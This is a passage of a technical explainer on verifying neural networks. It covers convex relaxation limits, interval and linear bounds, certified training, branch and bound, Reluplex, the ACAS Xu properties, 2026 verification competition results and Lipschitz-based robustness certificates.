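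Better lines would not have lowered the bound of 3. The tightest convex shape around the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle whose sides are the upper line and the two halves of the ReLU. A shape is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, which makes optimisation over the shape tractable. Salman and colleagues considered the best possible method of this type, which uses the whole triangle for every neuron and optimises over all the triangles together. This method also gives 3 in the running example, because each triangle allows values up to 1.5 at the input (1, 0), where both ReLUs receive 1 and return 1.

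Salman and colleagues proved that this optimum limits a large family of verifiers, and they called the limit the convex relaxation barrier. The family includes methods that work directly with lines, as well as dual methods, which penalize broken constraints instead of forbidding them and search for the penalties that give the best bound. Even the dual methods that start from the exact ReLU instead of the triangle reach the same limit.

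The barrier matters in practice only if existing tools come close to it and it is far from the exact answer. To test this, Salman and colleagues computed the tightest bounds the relaxations allow by solving separate optimisation problems for the neurons, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For handwritten-digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest that any of the relaxations could prove harmless. For small colour photographs, the factor was 1.5 to 2. The tightest bounds were only slightly better than those from the fast methods.

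These factors come from ten images per dataset, and they may overstate the problem because an attack doesn't always find the smallest harmful perturbation. Another of their experiments avoids this weakness by using an exact solver. For one small digit network with ε = 0.03, between 4.18% and 5.78% of test images were misclassified or could be made so by a perturbation. The best relaxation could guarantee only that the share was at most 10.04%.

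The barrier applies only to methods that treat a ReLU as a function of one number, z, so other methods can avoid it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still handles one neuron at a time but also uses the inputs that make up z. In the running example, h1 is the larger of 0 and x1 + x2. Both are at most 1 + x2, so h1 ≤ 1 + x2. By the same argument, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, so the algorithm generates them only as needed. On standard test networks, a fast version of the method proved more than the best method subject to the barrier.

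Other methods relax several neurons together. For any two numbers, |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so here it is at most 2. Since ReLU(z) is never more than |z|, it follows that h1 + h2 ≤ 2. This joint constraint also gives the exact answer, because it rules out the impossible pair that the intervals allowed. A large network has far too many groups of neurons to constrain them all, so the difficulty is choosing which ones to constrain. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* breaks a deep network into many two-layer ones and uses zonotopes to preserve some of the dependencies between neurons. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that remove impossible combinations from the relaxed problem.

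### What intervals can prove in principle

We could also look for networks on which bounds that are quick to compute already work well, instead of improving the bounds. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev published a proof that, for every such function, at least one of these networks also has interval bounds close to the function's true range. Albarghouthi notes that such results carry over to any method more precise than intervals, but that the known construction probably needs a network of exponential size.

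Mirman and colleagues then found a requirement that no such network can meet. Take three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, and require a negative output at the outer two and a positive output at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be correct within any distance below 1 of each point. One that achieves this is

f(x) = 1 − |x| = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Suppose a verifier uses intervals on the region from −r to r. Each ReLU has the range [0, r], so the computed range of f is [1 − 2r, 1]. The verifier can then prove that f is positive on this region only if r is below 0.5, although f is positive there for every r below 1. The computed range is too wide because the intervals again allow both ReLUs to be r at the same input, which is impossible.

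A different network might allow a proof at 0.9 or 0.99, but Mirman and colleagues proved that no network allows one at every radius below 1. A network that is correct at all those radii must change sign at −1 and at 1, and because it is continuous, its output at both points is exactly 0. They also showed that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, the interval bounds for some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. Here the bounds include 0 for some interval strictly between −1 and 1, so the proof fails at some radius below 1.

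The two theorems are compatible because the 2020 result allows a small gap between the computed and true bounds, while the three-point requirement allows none. The second theorem also depends on the network's operations. If |x| is a single operation with its own interval rule, the computed range of f becomes [1 − r, 1], which is the true range. In preliminary experiments, however, Mirman and colleagues found that replacing ReLUs with such functions made real networks no easier to train or verify.

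A stronger result holds for networks with one hidden layer. The points are spaced 2 apart, their labels alternate between 1 and −1, and the network must output exactly the label at each point. With nine or more points, intervals can't prove that any such network is correct within a distance of 0.5 of every point. At a distance of 0.1, the same is true with 25 or more points. Yet for every distance below 1, there is a network with one hidden layer that classifies everything within that distance of the points correctly.

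Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the poor certified accuracies of real image classifiers. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for this because its regions extend to the boundary between classes. Image benchmarks generally use a much smaller ε, and the 2020 theorem applies at that size. The one-layer theorem covers smaller regions, but most image networks have many layers. The practical difficulty may therefore be training provable networks of a reasonable size.

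### Training a network so that its bounds are tight

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the scores are on the training examples. Certified training computes bounds on the scores over a whole ball around each example and bases the loss on the worst scores the bounds allow, which are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. Because the bounds are formulas in the weights, the usual training methods can reduce this loss too. The network gradually becomes less sensitive to perturbations, and its bounds become tighter.

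The running example shows how accuracy could be lost. The network g = ReLU(2·x1) has the same range as y, and interval arithmetic computes that range exactly because no two hidden units share an input. But g ignores x2. At the input (0, 1), it returns 0, while the original network returns 1. g is therefore easier to verify than the original network, but less accurate if the task depends on x2.

Salman and colleagues provide figures for an early method of certified training that uses linear bounds, which Wong and Kolter published in 2018. The networks read handwritten digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that a network gets wrong or that an allowed perturbation could make it get wrong. At ε = 0.1, a network trained adversarially, on attacked images and without bounds, had a test error of 3.33%, but fast linear bounds could only guarantee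 that its robust error was at most 71.34%. Certified training raised the test error to 4.09% and lowered the guaranteed limit on robust error to 18.32%.

The price rises quickly for larger perturbations, as the results for certified training show:

| ε | Ordinary test error | Exact robust error | Limit proved by fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 18.32% |
| 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% | 41.67% |
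| 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 66.85% |
| 0.4 | 67.97% | 83.17% | 87.89% |

Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of 0.4 is severe. The networks are also very small, and later methods may lose less. The last two columns are close at every ε, so by this stage most of the guaranteed error is real and tighter bounds could reduce it only slightly. The exact solver also finished within its one-hour limit on these networks, which it often failed to do on the others.

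Intervals give the loosest bounds on ordinary networks, but they can work well for training. According to Salman and colleagues, a 2018 method by Gowal and others used intervals and, with careful tuning, achieved the best verified accuracy of its time. Training adapts the network to whichever bounds it uses, so bounds that are useless on an existing network may be adequate for one trained with them. This does not help anyone who must verify a network that is already in use.

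### Bounds for transformers

Transformers, the design behind most large language models, are harder to bound than networks of affine steps and ReLUs. Their main component, self-attention, takes a weighted average of information from different parts of the input. The network also computes the weights from the input, so a perturbation changes both the weights and the values being averaged.

Suppose self-attention averages two values that are both 10, and each weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The weights always add up to 1, so the average is exactly 10. Using a separate interval for each weight omits that constraint and gives a range of 8 to 12. If the values also vary, the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain numbers, which no affine step can express.

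One solution is to put a linear bound under the product. If a weight s is at least a and a value v is at least b, then (s − a)(v − b) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

s·v ≥ b·s + a·v − a·b

The right-hand side is linear in s and v, so a verifier can substitute it backwards as it does for a ReLU. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) used this approach to carry linear bounds through self-attention. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) instead extended zonotopes to L1 and L2 balls. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) added adjustable parameters to the bounds, much as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. This method verified many cases that existing methods could not, and its advantage grew with network depth.

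The competition tests verifiers on small transformers. Its vision transformer benchmark has two image classifiers with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and each colour value of a pixel may change by at most 1/255. The designers reduced the number of layers and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. They also left out images that basic linear bounds could handle, so the benchmark measures progress beyond those bounds. The cGAN benchmark has image generators, some of which contain vision transformers, with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary.

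For text, researchers usually perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words inside the model. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) encloses perturbed embeddings in zonotopes. Most points near an embedding don't correspond to any word, so a proof for a small ball around an embedding may not cover any change of wording. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) instead covers edits to the text itself, including ones that change its length.

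*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes to verify language models, with the tool CORA. For each nonlinear layer, CORA finds a linear approximation and bounds the error with an interval. This method is sound but incomplete, like most verifiers that handle large networks.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify the whole of a larger language model, the version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. It aims to show that the model's most likely next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same under a small perturbation. The method builds zonotopes from the model's derivatives and multiplies an error term by a safety factor. With ε = 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54%, but some of the certificates were unsound. With a factor of 2.0 the researchers found no unsound result among 450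 cases, 300 of them from BERT-tiny, a much smaller model with 4.4 million parameters. Nobody has proved that a factor chosen by testing is always large enough, so the 40% is not guaranteed to be sound in the way that the interval, zonotope and linear bounds above are.

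## Reaching a definite answer by splitting into cases

Bounding one neuron at a time gives y ≤ 3 at best in the running example, although the true maximum is 2. All of the error comes from unstable neurons, the ones whose input range spans zero. If we fix each of them as on or off, it either passes on its input or returns 0, and the whole network becomes a single linear formula. Each choice is also a linear inequality, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 for "h1 is on". Finding the largest value of a linear formula under linear inequalities is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables.

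In the running example, the two diagonals of the input square separate the four on/off cases:

| h1 | h2 | Part of the square | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right triangle | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| on | off | top triangle | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | bottom triangle | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | left triangle | 0 | 0 |

The four triangles cover the square, so y ≤ 2 holds everywhere on it. This is the argument by cases from the first section, in a form a computer can carry out.

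### Branch and bound

With 300 unstable neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, so a verifier has to settle many of them at once. The usual method is branch and bound, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out roughly like this:

1. Compute a bound with a fast, incomplete method.
2. If the bound proves the requirement, this problem is settled.
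3. If it doesn't, pick an undecided neuron and create two smaller problems, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. Repeat for each smaller problem until none is left, or until one of them yields a counterexample.

In the running example, the first bound is 3, which is inconclusive. With h1 off, y equals h2, which is at most 2, so the verifier settles that case without splitting on h2. With h1 on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits on h2 and gets 2·x1 and x1 + x2, both at most 2. It settles three problems instead of four. The saving is much larger in a big network, because one settled problem with 50 undecided neurons can cover up to 2⁵⁰ cases. In the worst case, the verifier fixes every neuron as on or off, but the problem is then linear and can be decided with a linear program, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

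Much current research tries to examine fewer of these problems. Ren and colleagues noticed that bounds usually improve with each further split, so their tool fixes several neurons at once, then searches for the point where the proof first succeeds. On 500 queries about image classifiers, this cut the average running time by 17% to 30%. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) instead reuse results from earlier queries. If a verifier has shown that no counterexample has neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off, the same is true in any smaller region inside the original one, so later queries there can skip that combination. This gave speed-ups of up to 1.9 times on tasks such as finding the largest safe perturbation.

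A verifier can also split the input region, which suits networks with few inputs and works for any activation function. If we cut the square into slices of width w along x2, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 2 + w, so four slices are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. But no finite number of slices proves y ≤ 2, because w never reaches zero. Splitting on neurons avoids this limit because it reaches the exact linear pieces after finitely many steps.

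### Mixed-integer programming and Reluplex

Instead of managing the cases itself, a verifier can hand them to an existing solver. Mixed-integer programming is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron h = ReLU(z) with z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, we add a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h = z. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. The switches turn the whole network into one optimisation problem, with no approximation.

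Solvers for such problems first let each switch take any value between 0 and 1. This gives the triangle around each ReLU again, and so the same bound of 3, which y reaches when both switches are 0.75. The solver then branches on the switches, so it also does branch and bound. Narrow limits l and u make the triangles smaller and reduce the branching, so α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds first when it uses this encoding on small networks.

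*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead uses SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving, which decides whether a mix of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. A general SMT solver can treat each ReLU as either on or off, but it may then have to try every combination. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming, to allow a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent.

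Their worked example has the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and repairs one problem at a time:

1. The output must be at least 0.5, so it becomes 0.5.
2. The hidden values must add up to the output, so the first becomes 0.5.
3. That value no longer matches its own input, which is still 0, so the input becomes 0.5.
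4. This input is x itself, so x becomes 0.5 and the second unit's input becomes −0.5.
5. ReLU(−0.5) is 0, which the second unit's output already is, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

Reluplex found the answer without splitting. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times, and it tightens the bounds throughout. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was enough for the bounds to determine the rest.

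"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compares Reluplex with four general SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple queries, each with a four-hour limit. Two of the SMT solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three almost immediately but ran out of time on the five that needed splitting into cases. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison didn't test how well the tools prove that no solution exists.

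### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the evidence is the counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. (This has nothing to do with complete verifiers.)

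The proof turns logical formulas into networks. It starts from 3-SAT, a famous NP-complete problem about formulas such as

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) and ...

Each bracket is a clause with three parts, and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not C" becomes 1 − C. A clause whose parts have the values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

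c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

If all three parts are 0, then c = 0. If at least one is 1, then c = 1, because the ReLU stops additional true parts from raising c above 1. The network adds up the values of all n clauses, so its output is n exactly when every clause is true. Finding an input with output n therefore means solving the formula.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, which would break the encoding. If every input is 0.5, the parts of each clause add up to 1.5 and every formula appears to be true. We can exclude such inputs with a second output that adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. This expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring the total to be at most 0 forces every variable to be true or false. The condition printed in the Reluplex paper mistakenly admits x = 0.5, but the theorem still holds because replacing that condition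 with this one repairs the proof.

The network is only slightly larger than the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every formula. Most computer scientists believe no method is fast on every formula.

### What worst-case hardness means in practice

The theorem is about the network of each size that is hardest to verify. If the common belief is right, every complete verifier will be extremely slow on some networks. But a particular trained network may not be one of them, and an engineer may not have to go through 2³⁰⁰ cases to verify a network with 300 neurons.

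The number of neurons that are unstable over the region matters more. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that when one set of interval bounds contains another, every neuron that is unstable under the narrower bounds is also unstable under the wider ones. Larger regions therefore tend to need more splitting. Katz and colleagues measured the effect on an aircraft network. Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the network's advice stays constant around one test point for a perturbation of 0.01, but 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for 0.1.

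Even networks built from logical formulas can be easy to verify. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 50 formulas that have solutions and 50 that don't, each with up to 100 variables. Four tools gave the correct answer for every formula. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the formulas are random and fairly small.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is built and trained, even when the function it computes is the same. For example, when z is between 0 and 2, a stable neuron that returns z could be replaced by 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z), which gives the same output but uses two unstable neurons. The benchmark generator ReluSplitter makes existing networks harder to verify by destabilising neurons without changing the function.

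### The aircraft networks in 2017 and 2026

The designers of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing the table with neural networks. They produced 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together take less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Each network covers a different combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

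Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted to cover all the inputs between those tested, so they wrote ten properties for Reluplex to check. The competition still uses these ten properties and now limits each query to 116 seconds. The table compares Reluplex with PyRAT, one of three tools that answered all 186 queries in 2026.

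| Property | Requirement | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks in 110 hours, no answer for 4 | Proved for all 45, under 3 seconds each |
| 3 | No "clear of conflict" in a set of cases with the intruder directly ahead | Proved for 42 networks in 7.8 hours | Proved for 42, under 4 seconds each |
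| 6 | Consistent advice in one region | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 10 seconds |
| 7 | No strong turn if vertical separation is large | No answer | Violated, 2 seconds |
| 8 | Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | Violated, 11 hours | Violated, under 2 seconds |

Running times fell from days to seconds, though some of the gain comes from the graphics processor in the machine that ran PyRAT. PyRAT's times also leave out about 7 seconds of start-up.

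A timeout does not show that a property holds. Reluplex timed out on property 7 in 2017, and the network does in fact violate it. A counterexample can also mean that the requirement was wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that these turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The violation of property 8, by contrast, was a real discrepancy with the original table, and the plan was to retrain the network.

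Four tools also found a counterexample to every one of the 2026 competition's monotonicity queries on these networks.

### The 2026 competition

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total. The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost, usually with a budget of six hours per benchmark. The teams chose the settings for their own tools, so the results show what verifiers can do in expert hands. A tool's points on each benchmark are scaled so that the best tool gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

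| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
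| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

More tools competed than in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven on 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won that year as well. Vibecheck is a new tool from a group at Stony Brook University that includes Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded" and wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the known techniques, including bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Bak's group also entered nnenum, an older tool that ran without a graphics processor and came eleventh.

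The last column of the table counts both wrong verdicts and invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid, so the 955 are not all wrong verdicts. The 150-point penalty can outweigh many correct answers. On safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT got 963 right but was penalized for 86. Its total was −3,270 points, so it scored 0.

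α,β-CROWN lost 56 of the possible 2,400 points, nearly all of them on two benchmarks. One was SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN got 59 of the 60 queries right and Vibecheck only 53, but Vibecheck won the benchmark because α,β-CROWN's last answer was wrong.

The other was the benchmark of small vision transformers. ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT may be right, but the designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools, because they removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. ACT received the full score because nobody produced a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN's score fell to 61.5 as a result.

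### Networks trained to be provable

Certified training should make verification easier because it adapts a network to a verifier's bounds. Konstantin Kaulen, another organiser, trained six image classifiers with recent methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

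| Images and perturbation | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
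| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5%) remained unsolved, which is enough to obscure a comparison between networks. Depending on how the unsolved cases would turn out, the true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the network in the first row, and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network in the second. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, even though its certified accuracy is clearly lower.

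The 2026 competition used 60 of these queries, 18 of which had previously timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck solved 33. Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds for one query that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, so a query can go unsolved even when its property is false.

### Proofs that another program can check

When a verifier reports that a property holds, it normally outputs a single word, so the user has to trust a large program, the solvers it calls and its rounded arithmetic. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee soundness and suggested having the tool produce a proof that a separate program could check.

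SobolBox is an extreme case of answering without a proof. It samples the input region, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports that the property holds if the values it finds are acceptable. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search can miss the true extremes. SobolBox still got full marks on two benchmarks, because its answers there were right and the scoring does not require a proof. On the cGAN benchmark, which uses image generators, two of its answers counted as wrong.

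For branch and bound, a checkable proof can consist of the list of settled cases, with a few numbers for each. In the running example, three cases are enough to rule out y > 2:

- With h1 and h2 both on, y = 2·x1. Multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2.
- With h1 on and h2 off, y = x1 + x2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- With h1 off, y = h2, which is at most (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. Adding half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of −x2 ≤ 1 to the constant 1 gives y ≤ 2.

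The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are correct. It never has to search, and it can use exact fractions. By Farkas's lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, so a verifier can always supply them once it has reduced a case to such a set.

The drawback is that a proof grows with the number of cases, whereas a counterexample is just one input. For property 1 of ACAS Xu, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, an average of roughly 37,000 per network. Better bounds would shorten such proofs, but nobody knows a method that keeps them short for every network.

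Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal of the competition is to require proofs for "holds" answers. The transformer results would then no longer depend on the absence of a counterexample. It would also matter less who wrote a verifier, or whether an AI tool did, because a bug in the search could waste time, but a correct checker would still reject a false proof.

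## Bounding how fast the output can change

A complete verifier has to start a new search for every input region, and each search can take hours. Computing a limit on how steeply the output can change avoids these repeated searches. After that, checking a new input takes little more work than running the network on it.

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function f if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

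for all inputs x and x′. Any larger number then qualifies too, so a proof needs only an upper bound on the smallest one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recount that the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz used the condition to settle when a differential equation has exactly one solution, because continuity turned out to be too weak.

The constant is global if the inequality holds over the whole input space, and local if it holds within a smaller region. The function x² is continuous everywhere but has no global constant, because its slope grows without limit. Between −1 and 1 the slope never exceeds 2, so 2 is a local constant there. The square root of x is continuous from 0 to 1 but has no constant on that interval, because it is infinitely steep at 0. A ReLU network always has a global constant, which is its steepest slope. For a classifier, the constant refers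 to the scores, because the label changes in jumps.

In the running example, the slope depends on which hidden units are on. Measured in the L2 norm, it is 2 where both are on, √2 where only one is on, and 0 where neither is, so the smallest global Lipschitz constant is 2.

### Multiplying the layers

Finding the smallest constant of a large ReLU network exactly means finding the steepest of its linear pieces, which is NP-hard. An upper bound is much easier to get. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it contributes a factor of 1. An affine step contributes the norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The product of these norms is a constant for the whole network.

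In the running example, the first layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). The squared length of the result is

(x1 + x2)² + (x1 − x2)² = 2·(x1² + x2²)

so this layer stretches every vector by exactly √2. The output layer adds two numbers, and the sum of two numbers is at most √2 times their length as a vector. The product is √2 × √2 = 2, which here equals the smallest constant.

The output is 0 at the centre of the input box, and the corners are √2 away. Since the slope is at most 2, y ≤ 2√2, or about 2.83. This is slightly tighter than the 3 from linear bounds, but the true maximum is 2. The bound is loose because it allows the steepest slope in every direction, while y rises with slope 2 only along x1, where the box extends just 1 from the centre. Towards the corner (1, 1), the slope is √2.

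The bound depends on the norm. In the L∞ norm, the corners are only 1 away and the smallest constant is again 2, so that constant would give exactly y ≤ 2. But each layer can double an L∞ distance, so the product of norms is 4, which gives the same bound as intervals.

Multiplying the layers' norms gives a looser bound on the Lipschitz constant as a network gets deeper. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its two layers each have norm √2, so the bound is 2. The bound is too high because it allows for both ReLUs being on at once, which never happens. If we apply |x| ten times, the true constant is still 1 but the bound is 1,024. Methods that analyse the layers together can give somewhat tighter bounds. For example, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports that its method tightened a bound from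 35.45 to 13.58 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

The usual way to compute the norm of a large matrix is power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. That stretch never exceeds the norm, so stopping early gives an underestimate. For example, a layer that doubles one input and leaves another unchanged has norm 2, but power iteration starting from a vector with two equal entries gives 1.58 and then 1.96. Underestimating L makes the network look more robust than it is.

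Gram iteration computes a sequence of upper bounds that approach a matrix's norm, and any of them is safe to use. The first bound is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never less than the norm. Replacing W by WᵀW squares the norm, so after k replacements we compute the same quantity for the new matrix and take its 2ᵏ-th root. For the first layer of the running example, which has norm 1.41, the first four bounds are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48.

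### The margin check

Suppose m is the winning score minus some competing score, and L is a Lipschitz constant of that margin. If the input moves by at most ε, the margin falls by at most L·ε. The competing class therefore can't win if

m > L·ε

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes certifiers that check this for each competing class, taking milliseconds per input. The argument assumes real arithmetic, and rounding can invalidate it even if the certifier is formally verified.

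If K is a constant for the whole list of scores in the L2 norm, then √2·K is a valid constant for the margin between the winning score and any competing score. The margin shrinks fastest when the winning score falls and the competing score rises by equal amounts. It then shrinks by √2 times the distance the scores move. The certified radius is m/(√2·K), where m is the smallest of these margins.

We can turn the running example into a classifier by calling the output "high" when y is above 0.5. At (0.5, −0.25), y is 1, so the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. This radius is exact, because y falls to 0.5 at (0.25, −0.25). At (1, 1), the margin is 1.5 and the certified radius is 0.75. The nearest input where y falls to 0.5 is (0.25, 0.25), about 1.06 away, because the slope along that path is only √2.

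A large margin proves little without a known Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same photograph. A standard network had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. The check also doesn't prove that the label is right, since a wrong label can have a large margin.

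### Networks with a built-in constant

For a network trained in the ordinary way, the product of norms is usually so large that the certified radii are close to zero. Designers therefore build a limit into the network, usually by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. Orthogonal matrices work well for this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths.

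Rescaling the weights alone does not increase the certified radius. If we divide both weight matrices in the running example by √2, the network computes y/2 and is 1-Lipschitz. But the threshold and the margin are halved too, so the certified radius at (0.5, −0.25) is still 0.25. To increase the radius, training has to produce larger margins while the Lipschitz constant stays fixed.

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where the constraint enters. Some methods add to the training loss a penalty that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. This only brings the weights close to orthogonal, so it doesn't guarantee the constant. Others compute W from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, one such formula turns any four numbers into a rotation, and training in effect adjusts its angle. A third group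 changes the training step so that each update leads from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Globally robust (GloRo) networks keep ordinary layers but compute the constant K during training and add an extra output for "not certified". This output's score is the runner-up class's score plus √2·K·ε, so the leading class scores higher only if the margin check succeeds. Training the network to pick the correct class therefore also encourages certified robustness.

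Limiting each layer's norm to at most 1 prevents a stack of ReLU layers from representing |x|, even though |x| is itself 1-Lipschitz. Many designers therefore replace the ReLU with an operation that sorts pairs of numbers or takes absolute values.

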